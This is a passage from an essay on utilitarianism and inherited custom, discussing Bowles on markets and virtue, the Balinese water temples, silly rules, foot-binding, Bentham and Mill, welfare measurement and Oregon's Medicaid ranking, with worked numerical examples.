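Bowles turns the thesis into a model with two parts. More reliance on markets reduces civic virtue, and less civic virtue leads people to rely more on markets, because markets cope with selfish people better than most other arrangements do. Suppose we measure virtue, *v*, and reliance on markets, *m*, from 0 to 100:

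*v* = 90 − *m*/2

*m* = 90 − *v*/2

Virtue and markets both settle at 60. If the decline of tradition then lowers the first equation's 90 to 75, virtue falls to 40 and markets grow to 70. Virtue falls by 20 points, more than the direct loss of 15, because people respond by using markets more, which weakens virtue further. As markets continue to erode tradition, virtue keeps falling and markets keep growing.

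Bowles finds that liberal market societies usually have no less civic virtue than others, even though prices can weaken moral motives. Some of his evidence comes from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and both get nothing if the other player rejects the offer. Researchers ran the game in 15 small-scale societies and found that groups with more experience of markets made more generous offers. The Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania who have little contact with markets, offered about a quarter of the money, while the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia, who trade much more, offered over half.

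In another set of experiments, university students in cities around the world played a repeated public goods game in which they could pay to punish one another. Contributions were highest in Boston, Copenhagen, St. Gallen, Zurich and Nottingham, and lowest in Athens, Riyadh, Muscat, Dnipropetrovsk and Samara. They were higher where the rule of law, democracy and social equality were stronger.

The difference came from how people used and responded to punishment. Without the option to punish, students in Samara, Dnipropetrovsk and Muscat contributed more than those in Boston, Nottingham and Zurich. Once punishment was allowed, players in the low-contributing cities often punished people who had contributed generously, perhaps in revenge. Free riders in Boston contributed more after being punished, while those in most of the low-contributing cities did not. These results suggest that strangers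 in liberal societies more readily accept one another's enforcement of shared rules. They don't show that people there are more generous to begin with.

Bowles thinks that markets may well crowd out virtue but that other liberal institutions more than compensate. Courts and police, for example, limit how much a person can lose by trusting a stranger. Suppose two traders get 4 each if both are honest and 2 each if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 3 and the honest trader gets 0. Honesty is then worthwhile only if the other trader is at least two-thirds likely to be honest. If the law ensures that a lone cheat gets 2 and the honest trader gets 1, the threshold falls to one-third. As with the utilitarian tennis players, people can keep up a practice despite more doubt about each other when misplaced trust does less harm.

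Bowles admits that his data cannot establish causation. Generous societies may find it easier to develop markets and fair courts, rather than becoming generous because of them. But the evidence counts strongly against the claim that market societies must eventually lose their civic virtue.

### What a utilitarian planner should count

Even in Bowles's more hopeful account, markets can spread too far. When a firm or a family decides to replace a favour with a payment, it considers its own convenience and ignores the small effect on what everybody else regards as normal. Bowles compares this to pollution and argues that some limit on markets would increase economic output even if nobody valued virtue for its own sake.

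A utilitarian planner can count this damage as a harm, as she would count pollution. If she wanted to reduce lateness in the invented day-care example, she would reject a fine of 10 shekels and consider a fine of 30 or an appeal to parents' consideration for the teachers. Crowding out is therefore a reason to calculate more completely, but not an objection in principle to judging policies by their effects on welfare.

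The planner still has to know about the damage before she causes it. The example used an invented number for guilt, which a real planner can't look up. She could try out a fine, but trials are much less attractive if moral motives don't recover after the fine is removed. Suppose a fine is equally likely to raise or lower welfare by 10 units a year. If she can undo a failure after one year, the trial's expected value over ten years is half of 100 minus half of 10, or 45 units. If she can't undo it, a failure loses 100 units and the expected value is 0.

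The first Haifa study followed parents for only four weeks after the fine ended, and the second for only three. Parents may have gone back to their old habits by the next school year, or they may have passed their new habits on to the following year's parents.

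## Inherited practices whose purpose nobody can state

People follow some inherited practices without anyone being able to say what would go wrong if they stopped. *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, describes how Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide, and then leave it for two days before baking it. Boiling alone would remove the bitter taste and prevent immediate sickness, so a cook who tested the recipe might decide that most of the steps were unnecessary. The remaining cyanide would then cause slow poisoning that could take years to show.

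Some critics of utilitarianism think moral practices can be useful in ways that the people following them don't understand, just as manioc preparation is. Their argument has four steps.

1. People copy practices from one another, and practices that help a group tend to last and spread.
2. A practice can therefore do good even if nobody knows how.
3. Someone who compares only known benefits with known burdens counts the unknown benefit as zero.
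4. So she will drop useful practices whenever their burdens are easier to see than their benefits.

This argument doesn't depend on selfishness, bias or mistrust. A careful and impartial calculator would make the same mistake.

### Burke and Hayek

Edmund Burke made a political version of the argument in *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790). He thought a state's prosperity often depends on "obscure and almost latent causes" that look unimportant at first, so people should be extremely cautious about pulling down an institution that has served them tolerably well for ages. He accepted some reform, writing that a state with no means of change has no means of preserving itself, but he preferred repairing old institutions to designing new ones.

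The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that no central planner could gather the knowledge needed to run an economy, because it is scattered among millions of people. In the second volume of *Law, Legislation and Liberty* (1976), he used a similar idea against utilitarianism. People have rules, he argued, because they cannot foresee all the effects of their actions, and he complained that utilitarians leave out "the factor which makes rules necessary, namely our ignorance". Act utilitarianism asks people to judge each action by those effects, so in his view it presupposes knowledge that nobody has.

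Hayek thought rule utilitarians had a related problem. The effects of a rule about debts depend on the rules about property, inheritance and bankruptcy. Anyone who judges the debt rule by its usefulness must take those other rules as given, without having shown that they are useful. He concluded that people can criticise a rule only by asking how well it fits with the others.

Ignorance of a practice's effects counts against using calculation to make decisions, but not against the utilitarian criterion of rightness. Even when deciding, a utilitarian doesn't need to know every effect, because she can use expected value and assign some probability to benefits she can't identify. If she thinks there is a 20% chance that an odd custom does 70 units of good in some unknown way, she should count that as 14 units rather than zero.

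The 20% is hard to choose. She can't estimate the chance of a benefit by examining how it works if she doesn't know what the benefit is. She has to estimate it from how often old practices turn out to be useful, which depends on how they came to exist.

### How practices spread before anyone understands them

Hume traced property to conventions that grew slowly without a plan. Hayek similarly believed that groups with better rules had prospered and displaced others. Since the 1980s, Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson, Henrich and others have used mathematical models of how people learn from one another to work out how this could happen.

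*Tribal Social Instincts and the Cultural Evolution of Institutions* (Richerson and Henrich, 2012) points out that information about the effects of different behaviours is often hard or impossible to get. People who copy the most successful person they know, or the majority, can then do better than people who rely only on their own estimates. A young farmer who copies a prosperous neighbour may not know whether the neighbour's seed, planting date or prayers made the difference, so he copies all three. The paper treats weighing advantages and disadvantages as one method among several that people use to decide what to do.

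Enforcement then keeps a practice in place. Suppose that each year a custom burdens a person by 4 units, and each of her ten neighbours gives her help worth 1 unit. If more than four of them would stop helping her for breaking the custom, she does better to follow it. Over time she may also come to care about it for its own sake. Richerson and Henrich suggest that people may benefit from this because they no longer have to work out their chance of getting caught each time.

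That sum does not depend on whether the custom does any good, so imitation and enforcement can preserve many different customs. Competition between groups is supposed to favour the useful ones. *Culture-Gene Coevolution, Large-Scale Cooperation and the Shaping of Human Social Psychology*, by Chudek, Zhao and Henrich, describes several forms of this competition. A group with better norms may conquer its neighbours or raise more children, or outsiders may copy it or move to join it. Chudek and colleagues doubt that foresight is the main reason useful norms spread, because people are bad at predicting complicated outcomes and leaders often have interests of their own.

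If this is right, people can benefit from an institution without knowing why. Richerson and Henrich's example is monogamous marriage, which they think benefits whole societies under certain conditions. Few people who marry understand those benefits, and people don't choose monogamy to produce them.

Competition between groups can be slow to spread a helpful norm. Suppose a tenth of all groups have the norm, and the ratio of groups with it to groups without it rises by 20% each generation. The norm then needs about 24 generations, or 600 years, to reach nine groups in ten. Chudek and colleagues cite evidence from New Guinea that change through conquest, the slowest form, can take 500 to 1,000 years. Copying and migration can work faster. Still, a practice that spread over centuries is better evidence of what helped groups in the conditions where it spread than of what would help a society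 with antibiotics, cities and contraception.

### The water temples of Bali

A famous modern example of an overlooked function comes from Bali, where farmers have grown rice on irrigated terraces for about a thousand years. They belong to subaks, associations of typically 50 to 400 members who share a source of water. *Re-examining balinese subaks through the lens of cultural multilevel selection* (Brooks, Reyes-García and Burnside, 2017) reports that the elected heads of neighbouring subaks meet each year at regional water temples to coordinate their planting. Farmers also make offerings to the water gods through a long series of rituals.

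The anthropologist Stephen Lansing argued that this religious calendar solved a difficult farming problem. If everyone plants at once, their fields all need water at the same time and there isn't enough. But if they plant at different times, rats, insects and diseases can always move to a growing crop somewhere, whereas the pests starve when a large area lies fallow together.

*Adaptive self-organization of Bali's ancient rice terraces* (Lansing, Thurner and colleagues, 2017) models the problem as a game between two farmers, one upstream of the other, who each choose one of two planting dates. A full harvest is 1. If they plant on the same date, the upstream farmer takes the water he needs and the downstream farmer loses a share *d* of his crop. If they plant on different dates, pests move between the fields and each farmer loses a share *r*. Their total harvest is 2 − *d* if they plant together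 and 2 − 2*r* if they plant apart, so planting together produces more in total when *r* is more than half of *d*.

Suppose *d* is 0.4 and *r* is 0.3. Planting together yields 1 upstream and 0.6 downstream, for a total of 1.6. Planting apart yields 0.7 each, for a total of 1.4. The downstream farmer would prefer to plant apart, because he would get 0.7 instead of 0.6. But if they plant together and the upstream farmer gives up enough water to shift 0.15 of a harvest downstream, they get 0.85 and 0.75. Both amounts are more than 0.7, so the threat of pests gives the upstream farmer a selfish reason to share water.

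A planner who knew about the water but not the pests would expect a total of 2 from planting apart and 1.6 from planting together, so she would mistakenly tell the farmers to abandon their shared schedule.

With many farms, the best arrangement is a compromise in which neighbouring subaks plant together but different groups plant at different times. Lansing and the ecologist James Kremer built a computer model of 172 subaks along two rivers, using data on rainfall, river flow, rice growth and pests. *Relating traditional and academic ecological knowledge* (Ludwig and Poliseli, 2018) summarises the results. Water shortage was worst when all 172 subaks planted on one schedule, and pest damage was worst when each planted on its own. The temples' actual arrangement, with 14 groups, kept both problems low.

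### What the planners changed

Indonesia badly needed more rice in the early 1970s. As part of the Green Revolution, an international effort to raise harvests with new seeds and chemicals, officials gave Balinese farmers fast-growing rice, fertiliser and pesticides. They also took away the subaks' right to set their own schedules and told each farmer to plant as often as possible.

By 1977, farmers had planted the new rice on 70% of southern Bali's terraces. Harvests rose at first, but within two years local officials reported "chaos in water scheduling" and "explosions of pest populations", as Lansing and colleagues recount. Farmers then adopted one resistant variety after another. An insect, the brown planthopper, attacked the first variety. The second resisted it but caught a virus, and a fungal disease spread through the third.

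Farmers asked to return to the temple schedules. According to the National Science Foundation's *SBE Nuggets*, officials criticised them for religious conservatism and resistance to change. Many farmers went back to planting together anyway, and Lansing and colleagues report that harvests began to recover only after they did. Evaluators from the Asian Development Bank, which had funded irrigation works on the island, later accepted this finding.

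Invented figures show how a sensible-looking calculation could go wrong.

| | Crops a year | Tonnes per crop before pests | Share lost to pests | Tonnes a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Old rice, temple schedule** | 2 | 4 | 0% | 8 |
| **New rice, constant planting, at first** | 3 | 5 | 0% | 15 |
| **New rice, constant planting, later** | 3 | 5 | 60% | 6 |
| **New rice, temple schedule** | 2 | 5 | 0% | 10 |

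The planner's mistake here is to treat the 15 tonnes as permanent. But changing only the seed is better than changing nothing, since the new seed does better on the old schedule than the old seed did. Lansing and Kremer's model gave a similar result. IWMI's *Old Ways Restored after 'Experts' Fail*, a reprinted 1994 newspaper report, says the temple schedule produced the highest yields with both traditional and new rice.

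### Disputes about the Bali case

The planners changed the seeds, the chemicals and the schedule at about the same time, so it is hard to tell how much damage each change did. In *Comment on Lansing/de Vet's paper*, Hauser-Schäublin (2012) accuses Lansing of choosing evidence to fit his theory. She cites the anthropologist Andrew Vayda, who thought Lansing had ruled out other explanations for the pests too early. Vayda noted that the two main insect pests had been much less of a threat before the Green Revolution.

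*The Rise and Demise of Integrated Pest Management in Rice in Indonesia* points to the country's reliance on a few rice varieties and routine spraying. Insecticides can make outbreaks worse by killing the spiders and wasps that eat planthoppers, and this could have happened whatever schedule farmers followed.

Later events give Lansing some support. Schill, Ran and Ospina report in *Balinese rice production* that many farmers kept using the new rice, pesticides and fertiliser after the temples regained their role. If harvests recovered while farmers were still using these, the schedule probably mattered. But Indonesia also banned 57 insecticides from rice fields in 1986, which may have helped. The timing is also uncertain. Schill and colleagues describe a couple of decades of higher production before the trouble, while Lansing and colleagues describe about two years.

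The programme also did much good elsewhere. Average rice yields in Indonesia rose from 2 to 4.5 tonnes per hectare during the 1970s and 1980s, and the country, once the world's largest rice importer, was growing enough for itself by 1984. A utilitarian looking at the whole country could reasonably call the Green Revolution a success that included a serious mistake in Bali.

The farmers who used the calendar also probably knew its purpose. Ludwig and Poliseli argue that they understood how water, pests and fallow periods were connected, and according to IWMI's report, they had known for centuries how the system worked. In a survey of 150 farmers, Lansing and colleagues found that those upstream worried more about pests and those downstream more about water, as the two-farmer game predicts. Bali is therefore better evidence for Hayek's point about scattered knowledge than for the claim that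 nobody knew the calendar's purpose. The planners could have learned much of what they needed by taking the farmers' objections seriously.

Still, no farmer had to understand the pattern across a whole watershed. Lansing and colleagues simulated 10,000 farms, each starting with one of four planting schedules chosen at random. After each harvest, every farmer copied the schedule of whichever near neighbour had done best. Average harvests came close to their peak within ten cycles, or about five years at two crops a year. Copying the majority also worked, while copying a random neighbour did worse.

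Where pests and water shortage were about equally serious, the simulation also produced patches of matching fields like those in satellite images of six Balinese regions. The match shows only that imitation could have produced the pattern. Hauser-Schäublin and the historian Henk Schulte Nordholt think local lords had a large part in managing irrigation. If they are right, the lords may have planned some of what Lansing attributes to cooperation among farmers.

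The simulation has no temples or rituals, and the real rituals take up a lot of families' time and money. Brooks and colleagues suggest that the rituals also strengthen solidarity and reduce the need for policing. Nobody has tested this by keeping the schedule and dropping the offerings.

### Why a pointless rule might help

A rule might also be useful even if what it requires has no benefit in itself. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield explored this possibility in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (2019). They call a rule "silly" if following it has no direct effect on anyone's welfare, as with a rule about which colour to wear at a funeral.

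In the model, people decide whether to stay in a community or leave. Staying is worthwhile only if enough other members punish those who break important rules, such as a rule against theft. But thefts may be rare, so people seldom see whether anybody punishes them. Breaches of silly rules give people more chances to see whether other members punish rule-breakers.

Suppose a newcomer thinks it equally likely that her new town is strict, where people rebuke 90% of breaches, or lax, where they rebuke 30%. One rebuke makes the strict town three times as likely as the lax one, so her confidence that the town is strict rises from 50% to 75%. Three rebukes in a row raise it to 96%. If the town has one theft a year but a breach of the dress code every week, she can learn in a month from the dress code what would take years to learn from thefts.

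In the simulations, silly rules made communities more stable when members began to doubt one another, provided the rules took little effort to follow. When enforcement had actually broken down, silly rules helped people notice and leave sooner. Both results depend on the assumption that people who enforce silly rules also enforce important ones. In a town that polices clothing strictly but ignores theft, a newcomer would wrongly conclude that theft is punished too.

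A rule with no direct benefit may also help a group learn to enforce useful rules, according to *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022) by Köster and colleagues. They trained simulated agents to gather berries, one kind of which was poisonous. The poison acted only after a delay, so the agents had trouble learning which berry was to blame. They learned faster when eating it was taboo, meaning that it left a visible mark and other agents could punish whoever had one. Agents learned to obey taboos only after others had learned to enforce them. Adding a second taboo, against a harmless berry, improved the agents' overall results further because it gave them more practice at punishing offenders.

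The experiment shows how a useless taboo could support a useful one once agents are rewarded for enforcement. It doesn't explain why people would start to enforce a taboo, because the researchers built the reward for punishing marked agents into the game.

A utilitarian who examined these rules one at a time would abolish each one, since dropping it would save some trouble and hardly affect what people learned. But if she dropped them all, a newcomer would have little to learn from. This benefit still doesn't justify any particular silly rule, because a rule about hats would teach people as much as a rule that forbids pregnant women nourishing food. The utilitarian can therefore ask for the least burdensome rule that provides the benefit.

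### Harmful customs last too

The processes that preserve useful practices also preserve terrible ones. Henrich and Muthukrishna (2021), in *The Origins and Psychology of Human Cooperation*, acknowledge that punishment and reputation have sustained foot-binding, female genital cutting, and funeral cannibalism that spread a fatal brain disease. Competition between groups doesn't reliably remove such customs, especially if neighbouring groups share them.

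Foot-binding lasted in China for about a thousand years. The political scientist Gerry Mackie explained in 1996 why loving parents kept doing it. Suppose binding a girl's feet lowers her welfare by 30 units, and failing to find a husband lowers it by 50. If a share *s* of families accept only brides with bound feet, and an unbound girl fails to marry with probability *s*, her expected loss is 50*s*. Binding her feet is therefore better for her when *s* is above 60%, even though every girl would be 30 units better off if all families stopped.

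Parents who calculate case by case therefore have no reason to stop binding their daughters' feet alone, just as neither Whiff nor Poof had reason to push the button when the other did not. Around 1900, Chinese reformers solved this problem by getting families to pledge not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. Where enough families took the pledge, the custom disappeared within about a generation. The way to end footbinding was to ask what would happen if everyone stopped, which is also how Harsanyi defended keeping promises.

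Other rules survive because they benefit the people who enforce them. Singh, Wrangham and Glowacki (2017), in *Self-Interest and the Design of Rules*, argue that a society's rules largely reflect who has the power to enforce what they want. One study of taboos in Madagascar listed 39 rules about authority in the household, most governing how a man's wife and children had to treat him. A child could not eat before his father or bring a case against him, even if the father was in the wrong. In many societies, food taboos reserve the best food for men or the old.

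They also compare villages of the Kachin people in highland Burma. In villages that considered themselves equals, people owed their headmen no tribute, but where a chief ruled, villagers unrelated to him had to give him a hind leg of every four-footed animal they killed. The chief gained from this rule, and anyone trying to explain it should consider his gain before looking for a hidden public benefit.

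Singh and colleagues don't think all such rules are bad. People with power often want peace and cooperation too, and they may understand what a rule is for. When one Cheyenne man took another's horse without permission, the chiefs settled the dispute and announced that from then on nobody could borrow a horse without asking. We can explain a rule like that without centuries of selection, and a utilitarian can easily see its purpose.

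### Bentham and Mill against custom

Early utilitarians knew the argument from ancestral wisdom and rejected it. In *The Book of Fallacies* (1824), Jeremy Bentham pointed out that earlier generations had less experience than later ones. This answers the claim that our ancestors were wise, but not the claim that selection can produce useful practices without wisdom.

Bentham's essay on sex between men, written around 1785, is a better reply. England then punished such sex with death. Bentham went through the purposes others had proposed for the ban, such as protecting the birth rate, keeping men strong and securing husbands for women, and argued that the evidence supported none of them. He didn't assume that the ban was useless just because he could see no use for it. He never published the essay, and Parliament did not fully abolish the death penalty for the offence until 1861.

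Mill attacked the legal subordination of wives to husbands in *The Subjection of Women* (1869). He accepted that a general custom can be evidence of good results if people adopted it after comparing it with alternatives. But no society had tried equality between the sexes and then given it up. Men had power over women from the start because they were stronger, and the law later turned that power into a right. Mill concluded that people could not have learned from experience which system was better, because they had experienced only one.

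This is the strongest argument in the utilitarian tradition against treating old customs as proven. It also suggests how to estimate the figure that Hayek's opponent needs, the share of long-lasting customs that are useful. Suppose 30% of a large set of customs are useful, and useful ones are three times as likely as useless ones to last for centuries. About 56% of the customs that last will then be useful. But if powerful people protect the useless ones, so that both kinds last equally well, the share stays at 30% and a custom's age is no evidence that it is useful.

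A custom deserves more trust when many separate groups have adopted it, when groups that gave it up did worse, and when the people who bore its burdens had some power to refuse. The Balinese calendar does fairly well by these tests, since farmers chose the schedules in meetings and asked for them back. Foot-binding does badly because the girls whose feet were bound had no say in it.

### When to test a custom

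Even a modest chance of a hidden benefit can justify caution. Suppose a district follows a burdensome custom. Abolishing it would raise the district's welfare by 10 units a year if the custom is pointless, but lower it by 60 if the custom has a hidden function. A reformer who ignores hidden functions will abolish it, but abolition raises expected welfare only if the chance of a hidden function is below one in seven.

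If the chance is one in five, she should not abolish the custom everywhere for good. But she need not leave it alone, because she may be able to find out whether it has a function. The table compares her options over 25 years, assuming that five years without the custom are enough to show whether it does.

| | Result if the custom is pointless | Result if it has a hidden function | Expected value |
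|---|---|---|---|
| **Keep it everywhere** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Drop it everywhere for good** | 5,000 | −30,000 | −2,000 |
| **Drop it everywhere, and restore it after five years if necessary** | 5,000 | −6,000 | 2,800 |
| **Drop it in one district for five years, then decide for all** | 4,050 | −300 | 3,180 |
| **The same trial, but the district can never restore it** | 4,050 | −1,500 | 2,940 |

The gain from finding out before deciding, which economists call the value of information, is more than 3,000 units here. This is a strong argument against both hasty reform and permanent deference to tradition. An irreversible change that affects everyone is dangerous, but the last row shows that one confined to a small area can be worth trying.

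Information is valuable only if it could change the decision. Suppose a custom does 200 units of visible harm a year in each of 20 districts, and its hidden function, if it has one, is worth 70. Dropping the custom gains each district at least 130 units a year, whether or not the function exists. If a reformer dropped it in one district and waited five years for the results before acting elsewhere, the other 19 would lose at least 12,350 units, and the results could not change what the reformer should do. A trial is also unnecessary for customs like foot-binding, unless somebody can point to an enormous benefit.

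In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill argued that society should leave room for different "experiments of living", so that people could see which ways of life worked. These experiments don't need a planner. If families may quietly abandon a custom, their neighbours can see how those families fare. Strict enforcement keeps a custom alive partly by preventing people from finding out whether they need it.

But experiments by individuals don't work for every practice. A Balinese farmer who planted out of turn might have had a good year because his neighbours' fallow fields kept the pests down, and his neighbours would have suffered some of the damage he did. Only a trial across a whole group of subaks, continued past the first good harvests, would have shown the full effect.

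## Governments that maximise a measure of welfare

The officials who changed Bali's planting schedules were trying to maximise rice harvests, which are easy to measure. A government that wanted to maximise welfare would have to measure everybody's welfare on a single scale. It would also need people to keep cooperating once they knew how it made its decisions.

### Adding up welfare

A social welfare function is a formula that combines the welfare of each person in a society into a single score, so that a government can rank its options. The utilitarian version simply adds:

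*W* = *u*₁ + *u*₂ + … + *u*ₙ

Here *u*₁ is the first person's welfare, *u*₂ the second person's, and so on. Suppose a government asks people how satisfied they are with their lives, from 0 to 10. A new road would raise the scores of 10,000 commuters by 0.1 each and lower the scores of 300 people living beside it by 2 each. The total rises by 1,000 − 600 = 400 points, so the government should build the road.

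The sum makes sense only if a point means the same for everyone. *Jeremy Bentham* (Binmore, 2011) explains that economists often measure a person's utility by the risks she will take. The worst outcome under discussion gets 0 points and the best gets 100. If Maya would swap a holiday for a 75% chance of the best outcome and a 25% chance of the worst, but for no worse odds, the holiday is worth 75 points to her. But this doesn't tell us whether her 75 is more than Tom's 60. Binmore likens the problem to deciding which of two rooms is warmer when their thermometers may use different scales. The government has to choose an exchange rate between people's points, and its choice can determine the result. If each of the residents' points counted double, the road would lower the total by 200.

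Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no method of combining people's rankings of options, apart from dictatorship, meets a short list of reasonable conditions. Frey and Stutzer (2010), in *Happiness and public choice*, treat this as a fundamental obstacle to maximising happiness. But Arrow's proof used only rankings, which don't show how one person's gain compares with another's loss. Survey scores provide that information if they are comparable between people, and Frey and Stutzer accept that the scores are good enough for many purposes. Their stronger objections concern what happens once a government starts to act on the scores.

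### People respond to the policy

In 1976 the American economist Robert Lucas argued that a pattern observed under one policy may disappear under another, because people change their expectations and then their behaviour. The houses on the flood plain are one example. Stutzer (2019) gives another, involving a moral practice, in *Happiness and Public Policy*. Unemployed people suffer partly because others look down on them, so a government that wanted to raise average happiness might try to remove the stigma. But the norm that people should work if they can may also be what keeps generous unemployment benefits affordable, since it encourages people to look for jobs.

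Suppose 5% of adults are unemployed, with an average life satisfaction of 5, and everyone else averages 7.5. The overall average is 7.375. Removing the stigma of unemployment would raise the unemployed to 6, so a planner who expects nothing else to change predicts an overall average of 7.425. If people then search less hard for work and unemployment rises to 10%, the average falls to 7.35. The policy lowers average life satisfaction if unemployment rises above about 8.3%.

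As with crowding out, a utilitarian planner can account for this response if she foresees it. But her data come from a society that still has the norm, so she may learn little from them about how people would behave without it.

### The measure becomes a target

The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to collapse once a government uses it for control. Donald Campbell, an American social scientist, similarly argued that the more a social indicator is used to make decisions, the more people are tempted to corrupt it and the more it distorts the activity it was meant to monitor. A school judged by test scores, for example, may teach little except how to pass the tests.

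Governments have manipulated economic figures. Frey and Stutzer report that some stopped counting the long-term unemployed in the workforce, which lowered the unemployment rate. Several European countries, most notably Greece and Italy, used accounting tricks to appear to meet the euro's entry rules, which limited budget deficits to 3% of national income. Happiness figures would be easier to manipulate, because there are several ways to measure happiness and officials could choose the most flattering.

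Citizens might also misreport their happiness. Stutzer imagines regional grants that depend on reported wellbeing. In a survey of 1,000 people, someone who answers 0 instead of 7 lowers the average by only 0.007, so people would have little reason to lie on their own. But an organised campaign that got one respondent in five to give the same false answer would lower the average by 1.4. If every region did this, none would gain on the others and the government would no longer have a usable measure.

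This is a social dilemma for selfish regions. Utilitarian citizens would answer honestly if they trusted the government to use their answers well. Manipulation by officials is probably the greater danger, because a few people control the questionnaire and have a lot to gain from the result.

### The losers stop cooperating

The 300 people beside the new road lose 2 points of welfare each so that 10,000 commuters can gain 0.1 each. If the residents blockade the road often enough to halve the commuters' gain, the road lowers total welfare by 100 points. A planner who foresees this should drop the plan, but she would have built the road if the residents had been too weak to protest. Counting the effects of resistance therefore favours people who are able to resist.

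Ken Binmore, a British economist and game theorist, thinks this kind of resistance rules out utilitarian sharing unless somebody outside the group enforces it. He argues this in his 2011 article and in a lecture, *The Origins of Fair Play* (Binmore, 2007).

1. People judge fairness by asking what they would agree to if they didn't know which person they were going to be. John Rawls called this imagined situation the original position.
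2. Someone who is equally likely to be anybody wants average welfare to be as high as possible, so she favours the utilitarian arrangement.
3. When people find out who they are, some of them have done badly.
4. An outside power could hold them to the agreement. Without one, they can demand that everybody bargain again.
5. So an agreement lasts only if nobody minds which position they end up in.

Suppose Adam and Eve can choose between an equal arrangement and an unequal one in which a coin toss decides who does better.

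| | Winner of the toss | Loser of the toss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unequal arrangement** | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| **Equal arrangement** | 5 | 5 | 10 |

Before the toss, the unequal arrangement is worth 6 to each of them on average, so they would choose it if a court enforced the result. Without a court, the loser of each toss asks for another. They can therefore settle only on an arrangement in which the toss doesn't matter, and the best such arrangement gives them 5 each.

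Harsanyi reached the opposite conclusion from the same starting point, holding that people are morally committed to the utilitarian agreement they would have made.

Binmore's bargains are egalitarian only in the sense that they give people equal gains over what they already have. If Adam starts with 20 and Eve with 5, and each gains 5, they end with 25 and 10. People also compare gains on a scale they have absorbed from their culture, and Binmore says this scale reflects who holds power.

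The argument works only if people are self-interested. If Eve were a utilitarian, she would accept 2 because the total is higher. In *The evolution of fairness norms*, Seabright objects that purely self-interested people would cooperate only if they could watch one another very reliably. He also doubts that a sense of justice would have given anyone an advantage in such a society.

The losers' ability to reopen the bargain matters even more. Binmore himself relies on the folk theorem, a result in game theory which shows that people who keep meeting, and who care enough about the future, can sustain without a court any agreement that a court could have enforced. The unequal arrangement could therefore last if people punished anyone who tried to renegotiate it. It fails in his argument because he assumes that losers may appeal to the original position again.

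Robert Sugden, responding to the lecture, doubted that people settle everyday questions of fairness in this way. At a crossroads, drivers let whoever arrived first go first because they expect others to do the same, and they come to see breaches of the convention as unfair without having to imagine a bargain. Binmore replied that he also thinks norms evolve gradually, but that the original position captures something real about how fairness norms work.

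Binmore's best evidence comes from hunter-gatherers without chiefs, who share meat fairly equally and punish people who hoard it. But a utilitarian would also recommend equal sharing when food is worth most to the hungriest, so this evidence fits both theories. The Kachin chiefs, who took a leg of every animal, are a problem for both. Where a few people hold most of the power, the losers may be unable to renegotiate the arrangement.

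Binmore doesn't think a government counts as an outside enforcer, because its officials have interests of their own and somebody has to police them too. But he accepts that a trade union or a company could have a utilitarian constitution, since the courts would enforce it. His argument therefore allows for a public agency that maximises welfare within limits set by law.

### Should governments maximise happiness?

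Frey and Stutzer oppose making national happiness the goal of policy, and manipulation is only one of their reasons. They argue that maximisation treats citizens as "metric stations", who report how they feel and leave the decisions to experts. People also value having a say in decisions, so they lose something if a government gives them good results without that say.

Stutzer describes an experiment by the economist Benjamin Olken in 49 Indonesian villages. Representatives chose local development projects in some villages, and all the villagers voted on them in others. The two methods led to similar projects, but villagers who voted were much more satisfied with the choice and more likely to think it fair. A utilitarian can easily accept this result, because she should count satisfaction with a procedure as part of welfare. She may then find that letting people vote is the best way to raise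 welfare.

Another of Frey and Stutzer's objections is harder to answer. A government might raise reported happiness by giving people a pill, or by lowering their expectations so that they were grateful for less. They argue that a happiness total can't be used to decide whether a government should be allowed to do this. Strictly, it can, since maximising the total would justify the pill if the pill worked and had no bad effects. But that doesn't explain why so many people would object. Frey and Stutzer also point out that happiness may not be everyone's main goal. A single mother may care more about her responsibilities to her children than about how she feels.

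They want governments to use research on happiness to improve constitutional rules. Researchers would compare, for example, how satisfied people are under different voting systems or with different degrees of local self-government. Citizens would then debate the findings and decide what to change. People choosing basic rules don't know how each rule will affect them later, so they have more reason to choose rules that serve everyone.

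Those who favour wellbeing policy reply that general principles often give too little guidance. The economist Richard Layard, whom Frey and Stutzer quote, gives the examples of how to treat criminals and how to control traffic. He thinks governments can answer such questions only by asking what would make people happiest. In 2019 Layard, Paul Frijters and two colleagues proposed judging a tax change or regulation by adding up its effects on everyone's happiness. Supporters accept that people can lie in surveys and that a questionnaire's wording can affect the answers. But governments have to weigh one group's losses against another's gains in any case, and if they don't measure wellbeing they may rely on income or on whoever lobbies hardest.

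This reply shows that governments should measure wellbeing, which Frey and Stutzer don't dispute, but not that the total should decide policy. People have less reason to manipulate a number that informs a debate than one that automatically triggers a decision. The constitutional approach is close to two-level utilitarianism, except that Frey and Stutzer think the rules are legitimate only if citizens agree to them.

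### Oregon's first list

Oregon tried something close to pure maximisation. In 1989 the state decided to cover more people under Medicaid, the public health insurance scheme for people on low incomes, and to pay for this by covering fewer treatments. A commission would rank the treatments, and the legislature would fund as many as it could afford, starting from the top.

In its draft of May 1990, the commission ranked about 1,600 pairs of conditions and treatments, mainly by cost-effectiveness. It estimated how much each treatment improved a patient's quality of life, on a scale from 0 (death) to 1 (full health), and how long the improvement lasted. Multiplying the two gives quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). One QALY is a year in full health or, for example, two years at 0.5 on that scale.

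On Oregon's list, capping a tooth ranked one place above surgery for ectopic pregnancy, which can kill. David Hadorn, a doctor, showed how this happened in a 1991 analysis. A cap counted as a gain of 0.08 in quality of life for four years, or 0.32 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), and cost about $38. The surgery counted as a gain of 0.71 for 48 years, or about 34 QALYs, and cost about $4,015. Each therefore cost a little under $120 per QALY. For the price of one operation, Oregon could cap about 105 teeth and produce almost the same total benefit.

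Many people found this absurd, and the commission started again. Hadorn blamed the conflict on the "rule of rescue", people's strong sense that they must save an identifiable person from death if they can. Defenders of cost-effectiveness blamed the commission's rough data. A utilitarian could add that the list left out the security that everyone, including people who never need emergency treatment, gets from knowing they would receive it. Harsanyi called this an assurance effect, and estimates of what surgery does for the patient don't include it.

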